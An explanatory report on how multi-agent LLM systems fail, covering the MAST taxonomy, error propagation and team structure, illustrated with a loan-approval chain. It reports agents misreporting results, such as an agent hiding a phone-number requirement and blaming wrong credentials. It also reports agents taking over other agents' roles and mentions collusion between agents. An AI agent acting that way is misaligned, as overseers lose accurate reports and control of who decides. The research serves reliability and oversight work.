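# Failure modes of multi-agent LLM systems in finance, aviation and manufacturing

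## What a multi-agent system is and how errors build up in one

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several AI agents divide a task and pass messages, files or decisions to one another. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to instructions. Banks, insurers, airports and manufacturers have begun to try agents on work that staff used to pass to one another, and some have one agent plan, others act and another check. Dividing the work creates new ways to fail, because one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's input. Testing each agent alone will not reveal these failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Most of the evidence on such failures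 comes from experiments, while most publicly reported incidents involve an agent working alone.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), some writers use it for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. For regulated firms, the useful definition is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools, because those actions can move money or change records.

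A lender might process personal loan applications with four agents. The intake agent reads the applicant's documents and fills in a form, the verification agent checks the form against evidence, the pricing agent works out an interest rate, and the review agent decides whether the file is ready for a credit officer. An agent's role is the task and authority given to it by its instructions and software permissions. For example, the verification agent might be allowed to query a credit bureau but not to change the size of the loan. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input, as when the form passes from intake to verification. An agent or program that assigns the work and collects the results is called the orchestrator. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run, which an investigator would examine after a complaint.

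The insurer Allianz runs a similar system in Australia. Its Project Nemo, which started in July 2025, handles small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent oversees data security, and others check coverage, the weather and signs of fraud or work out the payout. An audit agent then summarises all their decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The agents take less than five minutes. The professional is more likely to catch their errors by opening the policy and the weather record than by relying on the summary.

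### Three structures

In a chain, agents work in a fixed order, and each takes the previous agent's output as input. The simplest form of the loan example is a chain. Reid and colleagues would call a fixed sequence a workflow and keep the word "agent" for something more adaptive, but they add that similar error cascades occur in workflows.

A central orchestrator breaks the job into subtasks, hands them to specialised agents and decides what to do with the results. If the credit bureau fails to respond, an orchestrator can try another source or stop processing the file, whereas a chain can do so only if somebody wrote that branch in advance. The drawback is that the system depends on one agent. The specialised agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division of the work affects everything they produce. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, counts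 centralised systems among the most widely used. Weber cites published case studies from one development platform, in which orchestrators and simple routers (which send each request to one suitable worker) were the most common designs in 2025.

Several agents can also answer the same question independently, after which another step combines their answers. *ORCH* (2026) does this with models from three providers. Our lender could have three agents assess income from the documents and send the file to a person whenever the agents disagree. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Real systems mix these structures, and researchers have begun to measure how the choice of structure affects the error rate.

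### Three ways for the loan to go wrong

Researchers at Berkeley have sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into fourteen named modes. Three broader kinds are enough to follow the loan.

Suppose the applicant normally earns £3,200 a month but uploads December's payslip, which includes a £2,000 bonus. The intake agent enters £5,200 as monthly income. The verification agent compares the form with the payslip, finds £5,200 on both, and marks the income as verified. With the new loan, the applicant would owe £1,400 a month in repayments. The pricing agent divides that by £5,200, gets 27%, and offers a low rate. On normal pay the ratio would be 44%, above this lender's limit of 40%. The review agent receives a file in which all the numbers agree, and passes it.

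Error propagation occurs when a mistake passes from the agent that made it to later agents, which treat it as fact. In a hypothetical factory example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K, and a procurement agent places rush orders for materials to make 105,000 units. Checking the format of a handoff would not stop either error. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checking handoffs against explicit rules, distinguishes correct format from compliance with those rules. A well-formed message can still break a rule on price, payout or authorisation.

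Role confusion would look different in the trace. Suppose the credit bureau does not respond, and the pricing agent, whose job is to calculate, estimates a credit score so that it can finish. It has then done the verification agent's job without that agent's tools or authority. Role confusion is harder to notice when a check is assigned to neither of two agents. For example, the intake agent's instructions leave identity checks to the verification agent, whose own instructions cover only income and debts, so the file goes through with the passport unchecked.

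Unclear accountability shows up later, when the borrower defaults and complains that the lender should never have made the loan. The trace may well show that the wrong income entered at intake. Finding that error is failure attribution, a technical job, and it does not settle who answers for the loan. Candidates include the credit officer who approved it based on the review agent's summary, the manager who deployed the system, and the vendor that supplied the intake agent. Accountability is the duty of a named person or firm to answer for an outcome, whichever software produced it, and the lender has to assign that duty before anything fails.

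### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a checker after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises to about 90%. Longer tasks are still likely to fail. At 99% per step, the chance of completing every step correctly drops below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

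The 90% figure assumes that the checker's corrections always work and never damage a good step. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, drops that assumption. Let p be the reliability of a step, c the share of errors that the checker flags, r the share of flagged errors that it repairs, f the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake, and b the share of those false alarms that end in damage. The reliability of a checked step is then

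p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

where p(1 − fb) counts the correct steps that survive checking and (1 − p)cr the errors that the checker catches and repairs. The worked example sets c at 0.8, r at 1 and fb at zero. If the same checker also spoiled a little over 4% of correct steps, its whole benefit would disappear.

Catch rates can be much lower than 80%. Dastidar tested his own company's business-analysis system on spreadsheet tasks and measured a catch rate of about 0.20 and a repair rate of about 0.75, with no observed damage from false alarms. These rates are per task, so they fit a per-step formula only loosely. If they applied to each step, they would raise the ten-step chain's success rate from 60% to 65%.

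The other assumption, independence, fails in the loan example. The verification agent re-read December's payslip, which shows £5,200, so even a far more capable model would have confirmed that figure. A year of bank statements would have revealed the bonus. If half of all errors come from documents that both agents use, and the checker misses those but catches 80% of the rest, ten steps succeed about 74% of the time. If all errors come from shared documents, the checker catches none of them.

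| Checker after each step | Each step right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Corrects 80% of errors | 99% | 90% |
| Corrects 80%, but half of all errors lie in a shared source | 97% | 74% |
| Dastidar's measured rates | 95.75% | 65% |
| Corrects 80%, but all errors lie in a shared source | 95% | 60% |

Models can make the same mistakes even when they don't share a document. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Having a model check its own work looks even worse. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when the author was hidden. Dastidar's system rescued six spreadsheet tasks with a small,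 separately trained checker and two when the model that wrote the spreadsheet checked it, though these numbers are very small.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance that a whole run succeeds. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50%, if no run ever has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that healthcare software successfully created orders in a patient-record system on 97.08% of attempts. Ten independent calls at that rate would all succeed about 74% of the time, but shared outages make failures cluster, and retries or staff fix some of them. One error can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a single coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed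 edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the experiment closest to the loan chain, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a financial-analysis system from researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output and looked for them at every stage. A program that compared figures with reference data found 91.9% of them in the researcher's output but 67.1% in the reviewer's, because later agents had turned the false figures into growth rates and then into prose. Between the same two stages, the detection rate of GPT-4o, auditing without the source documents, fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. The reviewer agent had no source documents either, so it could only check whether the report was internally consistent.

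In another test, 16.2% of the planted errors remained in the final report when every handoff was checked, compared with 58.4% when there was only one check at the end. I would not rely on the size of that gap, because the end check could flag errors but could not send the report back for correction.

In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the false number but the next agent failed to carry the correction forward, leaving a gap in the report. The models were older (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so the rates have probably changed since. But the original figure gets lost in later sums and prose less because of the model than because of what each agent receives.

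### What regulation adds

An ordinary software failure ends once someone corrects the output and compensates anyone who lost by it. A regulated firm must also keep an audit trail, meaning records complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct who decided what, and on what information. A trace may not qualify, because it can contain every message between the loan agents and still omit which version of the lending policy applied that day. Dataconomy reports that Allianz and the AI developer Anthropic intend to build systems that record each decision with its rationale and data sources. However, a rationale in such a log is itself model output and does not prove how the decision was made.

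Some decisions also need the approval of a qualified or named person, such as the engineer who releases an aircraft after maintenance or the specialist who certifies a batch of medicine. A review agent's approval does not meet that requirement, however sound its analysis. A regulator can inspect the firm and ask to see evidence of all this. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the regulator would use its senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

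So even if the applicant repays the loan in full, the lender could still be in breach because it cannot show who approved the loan or why. The ten-step calculation does not include this kind of failure.

### How far firms have deployed agents

The best count for finance comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full version had deployed agents, mostly for decision support. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. A loan chain that makes its own approvals would fall into the last of these categories. The regulators present the results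 as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector.

Other counts look quite different. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between that 93% and the regulators' 2% probably reflects a looser meaning of "autonomy" more than bolder firms. Seers (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, and a remark by the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating adoption claims with some skepticism because there is no clear definition or way to gauge the return. None of these percentages is specific to systems in which several agents work together.

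The evidence for aviation and manufacturing consists of statements by operators and vendors. In *Agentic AI*, Falconer (2026) interviewed airport operators, including those of Munich and Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky, about ground transport, passenger assistance and coordinating operations. Their challenges still included moving from experiment to production. In manufacturing, Weber describes an industrial vendor's product in which an orchestrator delegates to specialised agents. This shows that factories can buy such a system, but not how many use one.

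*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that firms across industries limit how much agents do on their own. In its survey of deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of its 20 detailed case studies used workflows that developers had defined in advance. The data date from April to November 2025, so the proportions may have changed since, and the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks.

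## The Berkeley taxonomy of fourteen failure modes

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into fourteen modes. The researchers, from UC Berkeley and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, found these failures by reading traces of the systems' runs. They now call the result the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The five systems they first examined completed between 13% and 85% of their test tasks, but developers can't work out what to repair from completion rates alone.

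### How the researchers built it

The first version, from March 2025, is based on about 150 traces from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a planner direct agents that find, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The researchers tried AG2, a toolkit for building agents, on mathematics problems.

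Human annotators read the traces without a prepared list of failures. They wrote down what went wrong, compared notes and grouped them until further traces turned up nothing new, an approach that social scientists call grounded theory. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately, marking each mode as present or absent. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

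κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.24 in the first round. After the annotators rewrote the definitions together, it was 0.92 and 0.84 in two more rounds of five traces each. The published score of 0.88 equals the average of those two rounds, so it is based on ten traces and three people who had already agreed on the definitions. Outsiders would probably agree less.

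A language model did most of the labelling after that. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and some examples. On ten traces, it matched 94% of the human annotators' labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was high partly because most modes are absent from most traces. The published error rates for o1 imply that humans marked a mode as present only about 16% of the time, so always answering "absent" would have matched about 84% of their labels. The model found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported were not in the human labels.

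When *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, its dataset, MAST-Data, had grown to more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks. A different judge might have labelled these traces differently, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that several language-model judges disagreed on detailed failure labels even with identical inputs and definitions.

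### The fourteen modes

MAST has three categories. System design issues come from how people set up the agents and their instructions, inter-agent misalignment arises while the agents work together, and task verification covers failures in stopping and checking. The table gives shares of all failure labels in the October 2025 version of the paper, so a run with three failures counts three times. These shares do not show how often a run fails.

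| Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | | 44.2% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent redoes work that is already complete | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
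| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | | 32.3% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information without asking | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the assigned task | 7.4% |
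| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | | 23.5% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
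| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check omits something important | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place and passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

These proportions have changed with each version. In March 2025 they were 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%, and an intermediate version gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The number of systems rose from five to seven after the first version, and the set of traces kept growing, so the changes do not show that agents got better at checking. A bank could not use the 23.5% figure to estimate what share of its own failures would come from poor checks.

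MAST labels what agents do at particular points in a run, so error propagation is not one of its fourteen modes. In the loan with the December bonus, an annotator would probably mark the verification agent for incorrect verification and the review agent for incomplete verification. Those two labels would not show that both agents had accepted the same £5,200. They also would not identify which agent caused the failure, a separate problem that other researchers have studied.

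One AppWorld trace shows how a mistake can persist through a handoff even when an agent has the information to correct it. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read the documentation, which required a phone number as the username, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it withheld the phone number requirement and reported only that the credentials were wrong. The supervisor failed to ask for clarification and, after a few more attempts, marked the task as failed. The loan's intake agent would similarly withhold information if the payslip listed the bonus on its own line and the agent passed on only the total.

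Role confusion accounts for 1.5% of the labels in MAST. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes took over the chief executive's job, setting the product vision and making the final decisions. The 1.5% figure probably understates the problem for regulated firms. If two agents each leave a passport check to the other, neither has disobeyed its role, so an annotator would record the missing check as incomplete verification.

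The clearest example of a poor check also comes from ChatDev, which was asked to write a chess game. The reviewing agent confirmed that the code compiled but did not run the program or test it against the rules of chess. The user had asked for moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the game required pairs of coordinates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case closer to finance, in which a chain of agents forecast the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

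Cemri and colleagues argue that not every failure is a checking failure, even if a perfect checker would have stopped them all, because bad instructions and poor communication create many of the errors in the first place. In practice, checking is also limited by the evidence available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a stronger checker cannot recover evidence that no earlier part of the system retrieved. Singh and Pawar's reviewer agent had this limitation because it had no source documents.

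### How much of this needs more than one agent

Many MAST modes also occur when an agent works alone. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the taxonomy to 310 runs of a single agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. With the model Kimi K2, reasoning–action mismatch appeared in 92% of failed runs and task derailment in about a quarter. MAST classifies both as inter-agent misalignment, and they account for 20.6 of that category's 32.3 percentage points. Ignored input and information withholding, which require a second agent, make up less than 3% of all labels.

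The share of failures caused by ignored input depends on how the agents communicate and what they are trying to do, so that low figure does not mean that communication between agents is safe. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model and labelled their failed runs with MAST. On a coding benchmark, ignored input became a substantial source of failure when an outside rule determined when the agent had to take advice. It was much less prominent on customer-service tasks.

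Some modes matter less than their shares suggest. Step repetition is the most common of the fourteen, yet Sebin and colleagues found it in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An agent repairing a server has good reason to query the same measurement twice. Fixed workflows should also reduce repetition and the failures of agents that don't know when to stop, which together account for 28% of MAST's labels. Most of the detailed case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* used fixed workflows, whereas many of the ChatDev failures come from agents conversing with few limits.

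Although the bank Intesa Sanpaolo took part, the tasks are mostly coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models, which include GPT-4 and CodeLlama, date from 2025 or earlier. A program can usually test the answers to coding and mathematics tasks, but a bad loan decision may look right for years, so a firm that counted only visible failures would miss many of its verification errors. Microsoft has since audited MAST traces in its work on simulated company workflows.

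Failures among agents that belong to different organisations need further categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. The paper's list for agents with separate private records includes collusion, which has no counterpart in MAST.

### What changing prompts and structure achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. For AG2, they first rewrote the prompt and added instructions for checking the answer. They then replaced a pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and let only the verifier end the conversation. They ran each version six times on 200 mathematics problems.

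In ChatDev, the new prompts spelled out the hierarchy of roles so that a junior agent could no longer end a discussion with its superior. The structural change sent work back for revision, up to a fixed number of rounds, until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that the work addressed all the review comments.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
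| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, from ChatDev's new structure. That test had only 32 tasks, and the number of working programs rose from 8 to 13. With GPT-4, AG2's new structure made no statistically significant difference, while new prompts alone added five points.

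The researchers conclude that simple repairs are not enough and that these systems need deeper redesign. The evidence that simple repairs fall short is reasonable, though it covers only two systems and one attempt at each kind of repair. The experiments do not test whether deeper redesign is needed, because nobody rebuilt a system from scratch and compared the results.

Sebin and colleagues argue that structural changes can do much better. They contrast gains of up to 15.6% from interventions such as prompt engineering with gains of up to 53% from adding an agent that summarises progress or a program that enforces stopping rules. The comparison is hard to interpret because ChatDev's gain of 15.6 percentage points itself came from a structural change, and because the post does not say whether its 53% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. In relative terms, ChatDev improved by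 62% from a starting score of 25%.

### Whether better models are enough

In the first version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues conjectured that more capable models would not remove all these failures. They compared agent teams with human organisations, in which competent people can still fail badly if the structure is poor. They also drew on research into high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. These organisations defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, which an agent does not do when it fails to ask for clarification. They also keep a strict hierarchy, which an agent breaks when it takes over a superior's role. The comparison is useful for design, but these two parallels do not prove that the failures would persist in stronger models.

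Sebin and colleagues provide a better test because they ran three models on the same kind of fault diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash identified 75.5% of the correct causes on average, compared with 28.6% for Kimi K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Its failed runs also had fewer failure modes, averaging 2.6, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini never lost its conversation history, while GPT-OSS-120B did in 24% of runs.

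Poor checking remained a problem. Gemini often found the right signals but stopped before confirming the diagnosis, and incorrect verification was much more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, although they later list it among the failures from which a system can recover. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that investigate computer faults, also found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure.

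*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites similar work by Kim and colleagues on faults in cloud services, in which the main failure modes persisted across models of different capability. More detailed message formats reduced communication failures but did not help when an agent received accurate evidence and invented a meaning for it.

So far, then, the evidence supports only a modest form of the claim that better models alone will not remove these failures. Model choice greatly affected how often the diagnosis was right. Newer models have since overtaken all three that Sebin and colleagues used, so a firm should repeat the comparison with whatever it plans to deploy. For verification, they advise requiring evidence from outside the model before a run can end, such as a monitoring system showing that the alert has cleared. For the lender, that evidence could come from a program that compares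 the stated income with several months of bank deposits.

### When agents debate an answer

MAST has few labels for agents that answer the same question and then try to persuade one another. Pitre, Hou and colleagues built a taxonomy for that situation in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). In most of their tests, three to seven agents answered independently, then had up to five rounds to read each other's answers and explanations and revise their own if they chose. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming.

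Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. Language models drafted and assigned most of the categories. To test the taxonomy, human annotators described the failures in 200 runs before seeing it, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

| Category | Failed debates affected |
|---|---|
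| Recovery: the group does not repair an error or keep a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus: the group settles on an answer in a flawed way | 83.4% |
| Coordination: roles, turns or the moderator cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence: agents miss, misread or fail to share evidence | 44.5% |
| Reasoning: an agent misunderstands the task or draws a bad inference | 43.3% |
| Communication: agents do not exchange or challenge reasoning effectively | 14.2% |

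The figure for recovery partly follows from how failure is defined, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost always failed to recover from an error. Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents kept to a wrong interpretation after being offered a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The researchers labeled the two groups using different instructions, which could inflate the gap but probably doesn't account for all of it.

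Agreement among the agents was often misleading. When most of them started with a wrong answer, the group corrected it only about a third of the time, and about a fifth of the time on questions about company financial reports. The agents' reported confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It rose by 10.5 points in debates that ended wrong and 5.5 in those that ended right. By the final round, it averaged 89 out of 100 for wrong answers and 93 for correct ones.

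These results support MAST's emphasis on checking, and also show that agents can mistake agreement for a check. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas going from three agents to seven made no significant difference to failures overall.

The agents ran on open-weight models, some of them very small, and their debates did not involve long workflows or shared files. The findings are therefore less relevant to the lender's four-agent chain than to the alternative in which three agents assess the same income. Answers were right 82% of the time when the agents agreed in the first round, before seeing one another's work, and 46% of the time when the debate went further. Harder questions probably account for much of that difference, but a lender could still record each agent's first answer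 and send the file to a person if those answers differed, even if the agents later agreed.

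## How the structure of an agent team changes its error rate

A team of agents can make fewer mistakes than a single agent, or many more, depending on the task and on whether anything checks the agents' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave every system the same instructions and tools. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

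### One agent against four kinds of team

In the independent structure, three agents work without communicating, and a final step merges their outputs. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their outputs. In the decentralised structure, agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid structure has an orchestrator but lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

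All the systems had roughly the same budget for reasoning, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone. However, the budgets were probably only loosely matched. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which implies that they used about three times as many.

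The table gives the single agent's success rate on four benchmarks and the relative change for three of the team structures.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
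| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the finance questions, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. These questions are easy to divide among agents, so one can study revenue while others look at costs and competitors. A single agent has to research these topics one at a time and often runs out of turns before it has gone deep enough.

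PlanCraft tasks can't be usefully split among agents, because each action changes the materials available for the next. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. In a loan application, agents could check income, debts and identity at the same time, but pricing the loan has to wait for the verified income.

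Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On two software benchmarks, the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases, though each benchmark had only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes it as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

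The rule may be even less reliable than that. It rests on a statistical term for how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises, and that term is no longer significant after accounting for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be expected because some tasks are easier than others. A firm would learn more by testing one agent and one team on a sample of its own files.

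### What "error amplification" measures

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's own summary of the study, describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. An earlier version of the paper defined it as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. That definition cannot produce these numbers, because the single agents failed 53.4% of the time and either multiple of that rate would exceed 100%.

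The current version keeps both figures but calls them "trace-level" estimates, based on the tokens in the record of each run, and treats the ratio of error rates as a separate measure. The published success rates show how much more often the teams actually failed:

| Structure | Runs that failed | Compared with one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
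| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

On these benchmarks, a bank that replaced one agent with an independent team would have had 18% more failures, so it should not expect 17 times as many wrong answers.

Factual error counts are a better guide to what a checker does. Teams with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on the finance questions. Independent teams made 4.6% more. An orchestrator sees every worker's output before the final answer, so it can notice when two workers disagree or when one has missed a fact another found. Agents omitted earlier information in 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent work, 24.1% of independent teams' work and 8.3% of centralised teams' work. Numerical errors fell less, from at least 20.9%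 to 18.3%.

A central agent can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as something agents catch from one another, and predicts that it will spread at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where β is how readily an agent adopts another's error, δ is how readily agents drop it, and ρ(A) measures how strongly the team's links carry it (the spectral radius of the matrix of links). For ten agents that exchange messages in both directions, ρ(A) is 3 if nine workers surround one hub and about 1.9 if the agents form a line. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.25, the error would grow through the hub and die out along the line. The paper's experiments also found that errors spread quickly through hubs and more slowly in decentralised teams. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues if their orchestrators rejected many errors, since a hub that forwards everything is simply a fast route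 to every other agent.

An agent that merges the output of several branches can drop information that came from only one of them, so a single agent's warning about a forged payslip could be lost. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that this kind of loss happened often, and that the team's structure affected it about as much as the choice of model did. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) suggests comparing designs before deployment by measuring how each agent responds to a faulty input, then combining those measurements according to the team's structure.

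### Newer models and fairer comparisons

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test on three later models.

| Model | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

With each model, at least one type of team still beat the single agent, although the gain with GPT-5.2 was three tasks in a hundred. Independent teams did worse than one agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models, so their poor record does not hold for every model. The researchers' formula for choosing a structure had picked the best one in 87% of earlier test cases, but it wrongly picked the hybrid for all three models.

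Evidence from the newest models is thin. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, both as a single agent and as a team, to plan eight electricity systems. The team's plans cost the same as the single agent's for five systems and slightly more for the other three. But in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

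Many studies that favour teams compare several agents with one agent that gets a single attempt. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies, letting the single model also try several times and take the most common answer. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of the 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A vote on the same five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate cost money and lowered accuracy.

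Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how debate can do this. Suppose in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. Accuracy rises only if it starts below a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, debate helps agents that are right less than 67% of the time and harms those that are right more often. This would explain why strong agents gain less from working with others, although the threshold would differ between tasks.

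Agents that all receive the same documents cannot give one another new information. They can only reason more about what they have, which a single agent can also do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five team structures on questions that require combining several facts. A single agent with an equal thinking budget matched or beat all of them, unless something impaired its use of the material it was given. The case for a team is therefore strongest when the agents hold different evidence or when there is too much material for one agent to use well.

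### Five agents voting on one step

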